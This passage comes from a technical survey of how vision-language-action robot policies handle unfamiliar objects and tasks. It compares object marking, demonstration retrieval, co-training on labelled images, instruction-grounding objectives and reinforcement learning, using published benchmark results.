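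The heatmap has its own weaknesses. In LIBERO, the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box that a VLM trained on real pictures can't match to its name, so the developers gave w²VLA the simulator's object outlines for its LIBERO tests. Even with these outlines, success fell from 88.6 to 9.8 percent when the camera moved, because the policy had learned to link image positions to movements from a single viewpoint. The developers suggest converting the heatmap to three-dimensional coordinates, which would not depend on the camera.

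### How detector and policy errors combine

Suppose the detector marks the right object in 90 percent of episodes, and the policy succeeds in 85 percent of those. Let $d$ be the share of correct marks, $s$ the success rate with a correct mark and $w$ the success rate with a wrong one. The system's overall success rate is

$$P = d\,s + (1-d)\,w.$$

Suppose a detector marks the correct object 90 percent of the time, and the policy succeeds 85 percent of the time when the mark is correct. If a wrong mark always causes failure, the overall success rate is 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5 percent. A policy that scores higher than this on the same tasks without marks would do better without the detector. If the unaided policy scores 60 percent, the detector has to be right more than about 71 percent of the time to help. If it scores 85 percent or more, even a perfect detector can't help. A task that needs two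 correct marks, such as one for a bottle and one for a rack, would succeed about 69 percent of the time if the detector's errors were independent.

Marking can therefore improve results on unfamiliar objects while lowering a robot's overall success rate. If an unaided policy succeeds 95 percent of the time with familiar objects and 45 percent with unfamiliar ones, marking every target would raise success by 31.5 points on unfamiliar objects and lower it by 18.5 points on familiar ones. Overall success would then improve only if more than 37 percent of requests involved unfamiliar objects. A system could instead mark only objects whose names are missing from the training instructions, which is the check VLA² uses before replacing a word.

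A missing mark is usually less harmful than a wrong one, because the system can fall back on the unmarked image. If half of the detector's errors were misses and the policy still succeeded in 45 percent of those episodes, the overall success rate would rise from 76.5 to about 79 percent. The fallback requires a policy that still works without marks. Yu and colleagues trained theirs both with and without marks, and with text alone it did at least as well as a policy trained only on text.

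Published failure counts show which part limits a system. In the single-camera simulated tests from the table of marks, Lee and colleagues' system failed in 16.6 percent of episodes, and about a fifth of those failures were attributed to a wrong mark. If wrong marks always caused failure, $d$ was about 96 percent and $s$ about 86 percent, so a perfect detector would add only three points. On their real robot, half of the failures were attributed to marks that conflicted between cameras, and eliminating these conflicts might raise success from 68 to about 81 percent. In Zhong and colleagues' system, the VLM drew the right box in 149 of 150 separate tests, so nearly all of the failures probably came from grasping.

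With the VLMs' 70 percent accuracy on the bottles, multiplying the rates from Yu and colleagues gives an estimated 66 percent success rate for a fully automatic system, compared with 43.3 percent for detailed text. The estimate assumes that the bottles a VLM can find are no easier or harder to grasp than the rest. It could mislead, because the rates come from separate tests and a cluttered scene may make both detection and grasping harder.

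### Small, hidden and identical objects

Many policies receive images of only 224 by 224 pixels, in which a small mark can disappear. *Gaze Prompts* (2026) marks where a person is looking with a cross, drawn large enough on the original camera image that its arms are still about 12 pixels long after the image is shrunk. In simulated tests by Wang and colleagues, replacing a crosshair with a point lowered success from 53.8 to 47.3 percent. A larger mark helps the policy find the place, but it can't restore the detail the policy needs for the grasp. Mask accuracy also matters. In tests by Lee and colleagues, success fell from 83.5 percent to 65.2 percent when they halved the size of their masks and to 60.8 percent when they doubled it.

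The robot's own arm often hides the target. MOO and the box method of Yu and colleagues mark only the first image, which takes little computation but can fail if the object moves far or the view changes. Wang and colleagues call the planner again whenever the gripper opens or closes, so that the mark can shift from the object to its destination. Lee and colleagues track the mask in every frame, which adds 0.02 seconds to a 0.20-second control step. When their tracker lost the object for 2.4 seconds, it found the right one again in 94 percent of episodes. At 4.8 seconds, it did so in 64 percent, and task success had fallen from 83.5 to 52.5 percent.

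Tracking the target separately in each camera can mark different objects in different views. Lee and colleagues propose choosing one object jointly across all views, using its appearance and, if the cameras are calibrated, its position, but they have not built this. They warn that a wrong match would mark the wrong object in every view. Zhong and colleagues mark only one camera's image, which avoids conflicting marks but leaves the other view unmarked.

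When a scene contains several identical objects, a name or photograph is not enough to identify the target. Either the detector needs a description of the target's position, which VLMs often misread, or a person can draw the box by hand. Wang and colleagues used hand-drawn boxes to mark the destination slots in an egg carton.

Marking an object does not teach a policy how to grasp it. MOO addresses this by training on more varied objects, and DexGraspVLA by making repeated attempts. *Topology-Informed Visual Prompting For Vision Language Action Policies* (2026) draws the movement as an arrow, such as a curved path around the post of a rack, and trains the policy on images paired with the matching expert actions. The w²VLA paper suggests giving the policy suitable grasp positions from a separate program such as AnyGrasp, but does not test this.

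## Retrieving demonstrations and past successes

Demonstration retrieval gives a policy examples of how to move, which it can't get from a web search revealing that Moutai comes in a bottle or a mask showing where the bottle stands. The system searches a memory of recorded robot behaviour for moments that resemble the present one and uses what the robot did then to choose the next action. In principle, this lets a policy perform a task it never trained on, but many of these systems need someone to record the new task first, which takes much more effort than typing a name or taking five photographs.

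### From the current image to a recorded action

A typical system works like this:

1. It cuts each demonstration into moments. For each one, it stores the camera images, the robot's joint positions, the instruction and the chunk of actions that came next.
2. During an episode, it turns the current image into an embedding and measures the distance to every stored embedding.
3. It fetches the closest entries, usually between one and four.
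4. It adds them to the policy's input, mixes their actions with the policy's own, or does both.
5. It gives the recorded actions less weight as the distance grows.

Suppose a robot has to push a saucer and its memory holds three moments. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. The current image has the embedding (0.50, 0.50).

| Stored moment | Embedding | Distance | Recorded action |
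|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.53, 0.54) | 0.05 | 2 cm left |
| B | (0.50, 0.62) | 0.12 | 1 cm left |
| C | (0.80, 0.90) | 0.50 | 3 cm left |

A system that fetches two entries takes A and B. Suppose the policy on its own would move the gripper 1 cm to the right. A common way to combine the two is

$$a_{\text{new}} = e^{-\lambda d}\,a' + (1-e^{-\lambda d})\,a_{\text{policy}},$$

where $a'$ is the action from the closest entry, $d$ is its distance and $\lambda$ is a constant that the developer sets. With $\lambda = 10$, A gets a weight of $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, and the gripper moves about 0.8 cm to the left. If C were the only entry, its weight would be below 0.01, and the robot would do almost exactly what the policy proposed.

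The distance measures how alike two images are, and the old action may no longer fit even when they are very alike. If the saucer has moved five centimetres since A but the rest of the table looks the same, the distance may be just as small, and the gripper will still go left.

### Demonstrations as examples in the input

Language models can often learn a new task from a few examples in their input, which is called in-context learning. *RICL* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) reports that policies trained only to imitate don't acquire this ability. It was added to a version of π0-FAST through further training on 400 demonstrations of 20 simple tasks. For every moment in a demonstration, the policy received the four most similar moments from the other demonstrations and had to predict the right actions. After this training, a user can teach the policy a new task by recording 10 to 20 demonstrations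 and adding them to the memory it retrieves from, without changing any weights.

Sridhar and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with eight tasks, using 20 demonstrations and ten attempts per task. The objects included a squeegee and an idli plate, which is used to steam rice cakes. The original policy completed the task in 2 of 80 attempts and the retrained one in 25. The retrained policy completed at least an early step in up to 84 percent of attempts, compared with 21 percent for the original. Retrieval therefore helped more with approaching the right object than with finishing the task. With only five demonstrations in memory, the retrained policy began to behave like the original and once moved an apple instead of the idli plate.

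Ordinary fine-tuning of π0-FAST on the same demonstrations gave a success rate of 31.67 percent, which Sridhar and colleagues call comparable to their retrieval policy's 31.25 percent. The two averages cover different tasks, because they did not run the fine-tuned π0-FAST on the two kitchen-sink tasks. Fine-tuning the retrieval policy on the new demonstrations raised its success rate to 61.67 percent. A user who has already recorded 20 demonstrations and can do some training would therefore do better to fine-tune the retrieval policy on them than to use them for retrieval alone.

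RICL also mixes in the closest recorded action, but it mixes the probabilities of action tokens, not distances in centimetres. In the saucer example, each token recorded in A would have a probability of at least 0.61, so a policy that always chose the most likely token would copy A, whatever its own network predicted. With $\lambda = 10$, this happens whenever $d$ is below about 0.07. But when Sridhar and colleagues replayed the nearest recorded action without the network, success was low on the three tasks they tried. The full policy also sometimes solved a task in a way that wasn't demonstrated. For example, it pushed the idli plate from the side, although in every demonstration the gripper had dipped into the hollows to move it across.

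*Retrieval-VLA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) avoids retraining. Its system finds the stored instruction closest to the current one, outlines the objects with a detector and a segmentation model, and reduces each outline to between one and eight keypoints. The distance $d$ is the average distance between the keypoints in the current image and those in the demonstration. The system mixes the recorded action with the frozen policy's action by the formula above. Because the system compares objects instead of whole images, a moved saucer would increase the distance and reduce the weight of the recorded action.

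Zhang, Wang and colleagues define the object categories by hand and tune $\lambda$ between 5 and 30 for each policy and benchmark. They write that a higher $\lambda$ strengthens adaptation when the example is close, but in their formula it lowers the weight of the recorded action at every distance above zero. The system always accepts the most similar instruction, however different it is, so if the memory held no suitable task, only the keypoint distance could stop the robot from following the wrong one.

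With 20 demonstrations for each of LIBERO's 40 tasks, Retrieval-VLA raised π0's average from 94.2 to 95.5 percent. Most of the gain came from LIBERO-Long, which rose from 85.2 to 89.5. π0 had already learned these tasks, so the results don't show whether the method helps with unfamiliar ones. A test in CALVIN, another simulator, comes closer to showing this because the demonstrations came from three environments and the robot worked in a fourth, with different textures and a different layout, although the tasks were the same.

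### Making the policy use what it retrieves

*RA-VLA* (Jang, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with earlier systems. Searching by appearance can return moments that look similar but call for a different movement, and the policy may ignore what the search returns.

To improve the search, they align the actions of two demonstrations of the same task by dynamic time warping, which matches corresponding steps even if one robot moved faster. They then train a small network to give matching moments similar embeddings and all other moments different ones. The network receives only images and instructions, because the correct actions aren't available when the robot attempts a new task.

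To make the policy use the results, they compute its error twice for each training example. $L_{\text{rel}}$ is the error with retrieved segments in the input, and $L_{\text{irrel}}$ is the error with random segments. They add a penalty,

$$L_{\text{adhere}} = \max\bigl(0,\ m - (L_{\text{irrel}} - L_{\text{rel}})\bigr), \qquad m = 0.01.$$

Suppose the error is 0.030 with the right segment and 0.032 with a random one. The difference is only 0.002, so the policy hardly uses the segment, and the penalty is 0.01 − 0.002 = 0.008. The penalty falls to zero once random segments raise the error by at least 0.01.

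They trained on three LIBERO suites and tested on the fourth, with three demonstrations of each new task in memory. The average success rates, in percent, include two earlier methods rebuilt on the same policy:

| System | Search by appearance | Search trained on actions |
|---|---|---|
| RAEA, which adds demonstrations to the input | 4.5 | 12.4 |
| RICL, relying more on its own action | 8.9 | 13.0 |
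| RICL, relying more on the recorded action | 4.7 | 20.9 |
| RA-VLA | not averaged | 38.5 |

On LIBERO-Goal, RA-VLA scored 53.2 percent with both improvements, 9.8 percent without the penalty and 10.2 percent with an ordinary image search. The policy without retrieval scored 1.7 percent. Each improvement therefore helped little without the other. Replacing the retrieved segment with a random one changed RA-VLA's predicted action by 36 percent on average, but by only 3.5 percent when Jang and colleagues trained it without the penalty.

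A policy can avoid the penalty by becoming more accurate with the right segment or less accurate with a wrong one. The training therefore rewards a policy for acting badly when the search fails. These tests don't measure that drawback, but the 10.2 percent with an ordinary search is consistent with it. Jang and colleagues also warn that someone could make the robot behave harmfully by adding bad demonstrations to its memory.

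With one demonstration per task, the success rate on LIBERO-Goal was 48.2 percent, nearly as high as with three. Long tasks remained difficult, with a success rate of 13.0 percent on LIBERO-Long. On a real arm, with four demonstrations of each new task, RA-VLA completed 27 of 48 attempts and the better version of RICL completed 17. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 4 percent of the time.

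### Recorded movements that no longer fit

The most direct way to use a memory is to replay the closest recording instead of having the policy choose actions. In *RAAG*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two systems that do this, VINN and RT-Cache, in the ManiSkill3 simulator. The robot had to put objects on a plate under 13 kinds of change, and the memory held one success for each of 256 familiar combinations of object and scene. VINN succeeded 6.2 percent of the time and RT-Cache 2.3 percent, while the plain OpenVLA-OFT policy succeeded 24.0 percent of the time. VINN's success rate fell to 0.7 percent with features from a stronger version of the policy, which succeeded 75.9 percent of the time on its own.

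Replay does better when the memory contains the new task and the policy can't perform it at all. *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes ReCAP, a system that retrieves demonstrations by a different robot arm or a human hand and learns how to correct them for its own arm. On five unseen simulated tasks, the policy without retrieval succeeded 4.0 percent of the time, replaying the nearest demonstration succeeded 26.0 percent, and ReCAP succeeded 31.5 percent. Most of ReCAP's gain over the policy without retrieval therefore came from the recordings themselves, rather than from learning how to use them. The scores suggest 40 attempts per task, in which case ReCAP's 5.5-point lead over replay could be due to chance.

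The path to an object depends on where the object stands. The gripper's position relative to the object at the moment of grasping depends mainly on the object's shape. RAAG therefore stores these relative positions and lets the frozen policy work out how to reach them. From the target's mask and the known camera position, it estimates where the object is relative to the gripper. It compares this estimate, $r$, with stored moments that involve the same verb:

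$$D = \lVert r_{\text{now}} \ominus r_{\text{memory}}\rVert + 0.4\,D_{\text{shape}}.$$

The first term is the difference in relative position and angle, scaled so that neither dominates. $D_{\text{shape}}$ is 0 when the two objects' silhouettes coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. RAAG takes the best match, looks up the relative position at which that attempt grasped or released the object, and works out the corresponding place in the current scene. Then it changes the score $\ell(a)$ that the policy gives each possible action $a$:

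$$\tilde{\ell}(a) = \ell(a) - \beta\left(\frac{a-u}{\sigma}\right)^2.$$

Here $u$ is the movement towards the target position and $\sigma$ is the usual size of such movements. Actions that lead elsewhere lose points, but the policy can still choose one if it strongly prefers it. The strength of the guidance is

$$\beta = 10 \times \frac{D_{\text{policy}}}{D_{\text{policy}}+\tau_1} \times \frac{\tau_2}{D+\tau_2},$$

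where $D_{\text{policy}}$ measures how far the policy's internal activations are from those in past successes. RAAG sets the thresholds $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ from distances within its memory. If both distances equal their thresholds, $\beta$ is 2.5. It rises when the situation is unusual for the policy and falls when the memory is a poor match.

The success rates on ManiSkill3, in percent:

| Policy | Familiar, alone | Familiar, with RAAG | Changed, alone | Changed, with RAAG | Share of gap recovered |
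|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 35.9 | 87.5 | 24.0 | 69.6 | not meaningful |
| The same after GRPO training | 93.8 | 96.9 | 57.5 | 80.5 | 63 |
| The same after PPO training | 96.9 | 98.4 | 75.9 | 90.0 | 67 |

RAAG raised success on familiar tasks by even more than the headline rise from 24.0 to 69.6, so it mostly helped a weak policy grasp things, whether or not they were new. The lower rows are better evidence about novelty, because those policies, trained by trial and error with GRPO and PPO, had nearly mastered the familiar tasks. RAAG recovered about two thirds of the success they lost on the changed tasks.

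For these results, RAAG used object outlines directly from the simulator. With outlines from an adapted version of SAM 3, it did almost as well, at 68.9 percent. In both cases, a separate component picks out the target before RAAG searches its memory, so for a bottle of Moutai, the system would still need a detector that recognises the name.

Searching by appearance alone scored 46.2 percent, so comparing relative positions and shapes clearly helped. But using a fixed example for each object scored 64.8 percent, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from having one suitable grasp for the object. Turning off the adjustable strength gave 71.0 percent, slightly better than the full system. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that the adjustment matters more for strong policies, because bad guidance can spoil more of their good actions.

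Adding a memory can lower a policy's score, as happened on LIBERO-Plus. *Global Prior Meets Local Consistency* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced OptimusVLA, which combines remembered trajectories with new actions and reaches 98.6 percent on standard LIBERO. In the comparison by Li, Wang and colleagues, it scored 83.8 percent on LIBERO-Plus, while π0.5 without a memory scored 85.7 percent. On camera changes, OptimusVLA scored almost ten points lower than π0.5. RAAG raised π0.5 to 91.3 percent. The gains were over 12 points for new starting poses and new layouts but almost zero for new backgrounds, as one would expect from a method that corrects movements.

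### Remembering failures as well as successes

*RoboHarness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores the results of past changes to the policy's input, instead of movements to copy. Each entry describes the scene, the task, the changes made, the outcome and, for failures, a diagnosis. Before a task, RoboHarness retrieves similar successes and failures, and a 32-billion-parameter VLM chooses what to do. It can recolour the target, erase other objects, simplify the instruction, split the task into steps, or move the arm back and retry. The policy stays frozen. After the task, the VLM adds the result to the memory and revises its earlier diagnoses.

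The developers filled the memory by running policies on the standard LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Spatial tasks, and used no demonstrations of the altered tasks. On LIBERO-PRO, π0.5's success rate rose from 2.3 to 57.2 percent when objects were moved and from 0.9 to 55.2 percent when the task was changed. Most of the tools alter only the image or the instruction, so π0.5 could evidently perform many of the movements once the input made the target clear. This fits the finding by Fang, Feng and colleagues that some policies succeed at a new task once the object from the old task is gone.

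The improvement is probably smaller across the whole benchmark. The results for moved objects cover only six tasks, on which π0.5 did far worse than its 20.8 percent average for position changes in LIBERO-PRO. RoboHarness can also retry, and Li, Li and colleagues don't report how π0.5 performs with the same number of attempts but no other help.

The memory seems to matter. In a cluttered scene, success was 19.2 percent when the VLM chose changes without a memory, 48.8 percent with a simpler memory and 60.1 percent with the full one. π0.5 alone had succeeded 31.8 percent of the time in a similar test, so adding a VLM without a memory may lower the success rate. Storing failures as well helped less than storing successes did. The VLM needed an average of 7.40 rounds to find a working plan without a memory, 1.47 with successes only and 1.07 with both.

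### Borrowing from other tasks

A user might ask a robot to do a task that nobody has recorded a demonstration of. *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests this with AGNOSTOS, a benchmark of 18 training tasks and 23 unseen ones in RLBench, a robot simulator. Thirteen of the unseen tasks (Level 1) share some kinds of object or movement with the training tasks, and the other ten (Level 2) share neither. Each system attempts every unseen task 75 times.

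X-ICM writes demonstrations as text. Each demonstration lists the objects' positions, as three numbers each on a grid with 100 divisions per side, followed by the main positions and angles of the gripper. A language model receives 18 demonstrations from the training tasks, along with the new task's instruction and object positions, and generates the movements for the new task. To choose the 18, X-ICM uses a network trained to predict a task's final image from its first image and instruction. It retrieves the demonstrations whose internal features in this network are most similar to those of the new task.

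| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 16.9 | 9.2 | 13.6 |
| π0 | 21.7 | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| X-ICM, 7 billion parameters | 28.6 | 16.9 | 23.5 |
| X-ICM, 72 billion, random demonstrations | 30.7 | 18.0 | 25.2 |
| X-ICM, 72 billion | 37.6 | 20.3 | 30.1 |

The larger X-ICM beats π0 by 12.6 points overall and by 7.7 points when it uses random demonstrations, so retrieval accounts for 4.9 points of the lead. The comparison also favours X-ICM because the simulator gives it exact object positions, which π0 has to estimate from images.

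One easy task, involving a USB stick, makes Level 2 look less difficult than it is. Both π0 and X-ICM succeed at it more than 97 percent of the time. Without it, the larger X-ICM averages 11.6 percent and π0 averages 2.5 percent. On a real robot, X-ICM completed a three-step table-clearing task in one of 20 attempts. Demonstrations of other tasks can therefore help, but these systems are too unreliable to use for a task with new objects and new movements.

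### Does the choice of demonstration matter?

In *When Does Retrieval Help?*, Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of choosing demonstrations for a RICL policy. They used 25 LIBERO tasks, with ten starting scenes and 20 stored demonstrations per task. The policy always received four entries. They removed the step that mixes in the closest recorded action, so the demonstrations could help only as part of the input.

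| How the system chose entries | Success | Entries from the right task, expert's states | Entries from the right task, policy's own states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 40.0 | 87.2 | 51.8 |
| Image and robot state | 36.8 | 87.9 | 48.9 |
| Features from the VLA policy | 40.4 | 83.1 | 38.7 |
| At random | 26.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The three informed methods all beat random choice on these tasks, by 10.8 to 14.4 points, but they are too close to rank. The evidence for other tasks is weaker because the gains varied so much between tasks. Allowing for that variation, the gain from image search could be anywhere from slightly negative to 29 points. Only the search with policy features has a range that stays above zero.

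The usual measures of search quality didn't predict success. Of the three searches, the one using policy features found the right task least often but had the highest success rate. Adding the robot's state improved the match between retrieved and correct actions on expert recordings, but it didn't raise the success rate and may have lowered it. All three searches also became much less accurate once the policy was in control, probably because its mistakes lead to scenes that no demonstration contains. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore result from failure rather than cause it. Developers should measure search quality during the robot's own attempts as well as on expert recordings.

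Demonstrations of a different task may still be useful when the movements are similar. In a successful attempt to put milk in a basket, the policy mostly retrieved demonstrations with soup and tomato sauce until near the end. Retrieval also mixed up putting a bowl in a drawer with putting it on top of the cabinet, and in that case copying the end of the wrong demonstration would fail.

Liu, Köster and colleagues suggest that the 26.0 percent score with random demonstrations may mean that even random examples help, or that the policy partly ignores them. They didn't test the policy without demonstrations, so they can't tell which explanation is right. The second seems more likely because the policy had trained on LIBERO before the retrieval training began, and the test includes common LIBERO tasks such as turning on a stove. The researchers kept only tasks on which image search had succeeded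 at least once in ten tries, which gives image search a slight advantage and leaves out the tasks for which the policy most needed help.

These results seem to conflict with those for RA-VLA, where a better search more than quadrupled the success rate of one version of RICL. That version relied heavily on the recorded action, so retrieving a better action directly improved the result. Liu, Köster and colleagues had prevented this direct reliance, and none of their searches was trained to match movements. RA-VLA without its penalty also did poorly despite the better search, so a good search is of little use if the policy doesn't act on the results.

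Each of the following controls rules out a different explanation for a gain from retrieval:

| Control | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | Whether the policy needed any help | RICL's original policy completed 2 of 80 attempts |
| Random demonstrations | Whether similarity matters | X-ICM scored 25.2 percent, against 30.1 with its search |
| The same recording every time | Whether the memory must fit the scene | RAAG scored 9.5 percent, against 69.6 |
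| Replay without the policy | Whether the policy adds anything | Replay scored 26.0 percent, against 31.5 for ReCAP |
| Random entries during a familiar task | Whether irrelevant examples do harm | RICL still succeeded 80 percent of the time |
| Fine-tuning on the same demonstrations | Whether retrieval is the best use of the data | Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as RICL |

*RAAG* tests randomly chosen memories as a control, but reports the result as 20.0 percent in a table and 29.9 percent in the text. The plain policy scored 24.0 percent, so it is unclear whether random memories made it worse or better.

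### New recordings and running time

The systems differ most in what they need before a robot can attempt a new task:

| System | What it retrieves | Training beforehand | Demonstrations of the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RICL | Moments from demonstrations | Once, on other tasks | 10 to 20 |
| Retrieval-VLA | Recorded actions | None | 15 to 20 |
| RA-VLA | Short segments | Once, on other tasks | 3 or 4 |
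| ReCAP | Demonstrations by another arm or a human hand | Once, on paired demonstrations | 10 by hand in the real-robot test |
| RAAG | Gripper positions relative to objects | None | None, if the memory covers the verb |
| RoboHarness | Past changes to the input and their outcomes | None | None |
| X-ICM | Demonstrations of other tasks | Only for the search | None |

The first four can extend a policy to a new task with little effort, but only with new data. A household robot with RICL couldn't put away a new kind of pan until someone had shown it how at least ten times. RAAG might manage without new demonstrations, since it needs only a past success in which the instruction used the same verb and the object had a similar shape. Its memory would contain nothing suitable for a new kind of movement.

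The porcelain bowl is an easier case, because retrieval would only have to match it to the black bowl in LIBERO's demonstrations. RAAG should be able to do this because its silhouettes don't show patterns, but nobody seems to have tested any of these systems on the Hard level.

Searching for demonstrations is fast, taking less than a millisecond in RICL and 0.18 milliseconds in RA-VLA with ten million entries. Processing the retrieved demonstrations takes longer. RICL's four examples make the policy's input about four times as long, and an episode takes about a third longer. RA-VLA avoids most of this extra processing by encoding its demonstrations in advance, so its running time hardly changes as it retrieves more of them.

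RAAG adds 3 milliseconds to OpenVLA-OFT's 84 if a second graphics card finds the objects, but increases the running time by 38.6 percent if one card does everything. π0.5 has no token scores to adjust, so RAAG has to generate several candidate actions and choose among them, and each decision takes 578 milliseconds instead of 244. RoboHarness reports 7.2 milliseconds per step for its VLM, but this is the total time divided over 1,000 steps. The VLM runs before the robot starts, so the actual wait is about seven seconds.

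## Training the missing knowledge in, or using a general model as the controller

Retrieval works around the gaps in a policy's knowledge each time the robot meets something new, but it doesn't fill them. A developer can instead train the policy further, or use as the controller a general-purpose model that can probably already identify Moutai. A retrieval system is worth building only if it beats these alternatives on success rate or cost.

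### More varied demonstrations

Fei and colleagues made their 20,000 extra demonstrations by replaying the movements from LIBERO's original demonstrations in altered scenes and keeping the runs that still succeeded. Before a final filter, the set had 4,000 runs each for new backgrounds, lighting, camera angles, wording and image noise, and 2,400 with extra objects on the table. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on the filtered set for 100,000 steps, using eight A100 graphics cards.

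Weighted by the number of tasks, the camera tests account for 5.9 points of the policy's 11.6-point gain on LIBERO-Plus, and the image noise tests account for another 1.7. Success on the camera tests reached 92.8 percent.

The added data closely resemble the test. The same program generated both, and although Fei and colleagues chose settings that don't overlap, the new camera angles differ from the test's by only 5 degrees. The camera score is therefore good evidence that a policy can cope with views close to those in its training data, but much weaker evidence that varied data help with other kinds of change. The closest test of that is the robot's starting pose, which the new data didn't vary, and success there reached only 30.3 percent.

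Replaying old movements also limits what the data can contain. Fei and colleagues left out moved targets because they couldn't reliably generate demonstrations for them. They also didn't vary the target object's appearance in any run, so the experiment provides no evidence of how a policy would handle a Moutai bottle.

The method would suit the porcelain bowl, though. A developer could repaint LIBERO's black bowl, replay its demonstrations and write the new name into the instructions. That might well fix the failures without a web search, but the developer would have to know about the bowl in advance.

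### Labelled images alongside robot data

To help RT-2 handle objects that no demonstration contains, its developers kept web images and questions in the training mix while the network learned to control a robot. In their tests with unseen objects, backgrounds and surroundings, the 55-billion-parameter version averaged 63 percent when trained this way and 52 percent when fine-tuned on robot data alone. The largest version needed four AI chips outside the robot and issued only one to three commands a second, according to Williams (2026) in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

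π0.5 uses the same idea in a smaller network. When Black and colleagues left the web data out, the policy got worse mainly at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object, while its average on household tasks changed little.

In *ObjectVLA*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a less resource-intensive version of this idea with a two-billion-parameter policy. They used the robot's own cameras to photograph 100 objects that were absent from the robot demonstrations, 20 times each. They paired each photograph with a question asking where the object was and a box marking its location as the answer. They also added boxes to the robot demonstrations, so that the policy had to locate the target before each action. The boxes are meant to link the two kinds of data, so that the policy learns to get from a name to a box from the photographs, and from a box to a movement from the demonstrations.

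In the main test, the robot had to move towards a named object, with at least three objects on each side of the table. An object counted as recognised only if the robot moved towards it in all four trials.

| Training | New objects recognised, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations only | 8 |
| With photographs, but no boxes | 19 |
| With photographs and boxes | 64 |

The gain is too large to be chance, but the objects were "new" only in the sense that the policy had no demonstrations of them. The training data included 20 labelled photographs of each object. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn an object from pictures without a demonstration, but not that it can recognise objects it has never trained on.

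The test may also have been easier than it sounds. Zhu and colleagues describe the 8 percent as almost equivalent to guessing, but a robot guessing among six objects would be right four times in a row less than once in a thousand tries. Guessing the correct side of the table four times in a row would succeed 6 percent of the time, which suggests that the robot mostly had to pick a side. Correcting for lucky guesses between two sides would still only lower the 64 percent to about 62.

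They take the 8 percent as a sign that robot training overwrote the VLM's knowledge, since the policy no longer responded to objects as famous as Pikachu. But the policy may have kept the knowledge without linking it to movement, and the large effect of the boxes fits that explanation at least as well.

Two further tests required the robot to rotate or push an object, not just move towards it. Across 20 new objects, it completed 39 of 60 rotations and 52 of 60 pushes, compared with 13 of 15 and 12 of 15 for familiar objects. Most failures came from the movement, especially insecure grasps, which labelled photographs, like detectors and masks, do not correct.

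For a household robot, the practical difference between training and retrieval is when the work happens. *ObjectVLA* proposes that a user photograph a new object with a phone and briefly fine-tune the policy. Lee and colleagues' system for finding a user's own cup needs about five photographs but no training, and a web lookup needs neither photographs nor training.

### Making the policy use the instruction

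Labelled images help little if the policy ignores the instruction, and extra data are not the only way to prevent that. Lian and colleagues changed the training objective in *LangForce*. Besides imitating the demonstrations, the policy is rewarded for actions that the instruction makes more likely than the image alone does:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid o,\ell)}{p(a\mid o)} = \log\frac{p(\ell\mid o,a)}{p(\ell\mid o)}.$$

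Here $\pi(a\mid o,\ell)$ is the probability of an action given the image and the instruction, and $p(a\mid o)$ is its probability given only the image. If the recorded movement has a probability of 0.5 in both cases, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the policy gets no bonus, because the instruction did not make the movement more likely. If the probability is 0.5 with the instruction and 0.1 without it, the ratio is 5 and the bonus is about 1.6. By Bayes' rule, the right side equals the left side. It measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction after seeing the action.

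One network produces both estimates. It has extra tokens that collect information for the action, and each token can use only what comes before it in the sequence. The tokens can therefore use the instruction only if they come after it; otherwise they have only the image. The robot runs with the tokens after the instruction, so the image-only version adds computation only during training.

On SimplerEnv, average success rose from 55.2 to 66.5 percent without new data. On a real robot with an unseen red block, successes rose from 2 to 9 in 30 attempts, which is still a poor result. If the method had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 4 percent of the time.

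The objective gives no bonus in LIBERO-Object, where the image alone identifies the task. The method needs scenes in which different instructions require different movements.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) introduces BayesVLA, which builds a similar separation into the policy itself:

$$\pi(a\mid o,\ell) \propto p(a\mid o)\,p(\ell\mid o,a).$$

The first factor proposes movements that make sense in the scene, and the second selects those that fit the instruction. With a bottle and a bowl on the table, the first might propose grasping either, and the second would have to connect "moutai" to the bottle. The paper reports better results than earlier policies with unseen objects, instructions and surroundings. Both methods make a policy more likely to use the words its VLM has already learned, but neither adds new ones.

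### Practice in simulation

In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts tasks in a simulator, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. This method doesn't need an expert to demonstrate the right movements, but it does need a program that can detect success.

Reinforcement learning is harder for policies like π0, which use flow matching to turn random noise into a movement over several steps. The usual training methods need the probability of the chosen action, which flow matching doesn't give directly. *πRL* (2025) adds a little randomness to each step, which makes that probability easy to calculate. Starting from policies fine-tuned on only a few demonstrations, it raised average success on the standard LIBERO suites from 57.6 to 97.6 percent for π0 and from 77.1 to 98.3 percent for π0.5.

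Those are familiar tasks. How much practice helps with new textures, objects and starting poses depends largely on which part of the network it changes. *πRL* freezes the VLM and trains the action expert, so practice doesn't change the features that describe a porcelain pattern. It can teach the action expert to approach and grasp more reliably from those features, or to tolerate some variation in them. But if the VLM's features don't distinguish the bowl from its surroundings, practice can't add the distinction. Gains should therefore be larger on starting poses than on textures.

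The scenes used for reinforcement learning also matter. RIPT-VLA is a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained with reinforcement learning on the standard LIBERO tasks, which evidently didn't prepare it for altered scenes. In tests by Fei and colleagues, it scored 68.4 on LIBERO-Plus, against 69.6 for OpenVLA-OFT, and did no better on any of the seven kinds of change.

The ManiSkill3 experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues are more encouraging. On changed tasks, reinforcement learning with PPO helped OpenVLA-OFT more than their retrieval system did. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, so the two methods corrected partly different failures. But reinforcement learning improved success on familiar tasks even more, which widened the gap between familiar and changed tasks from 12 to 21 points.

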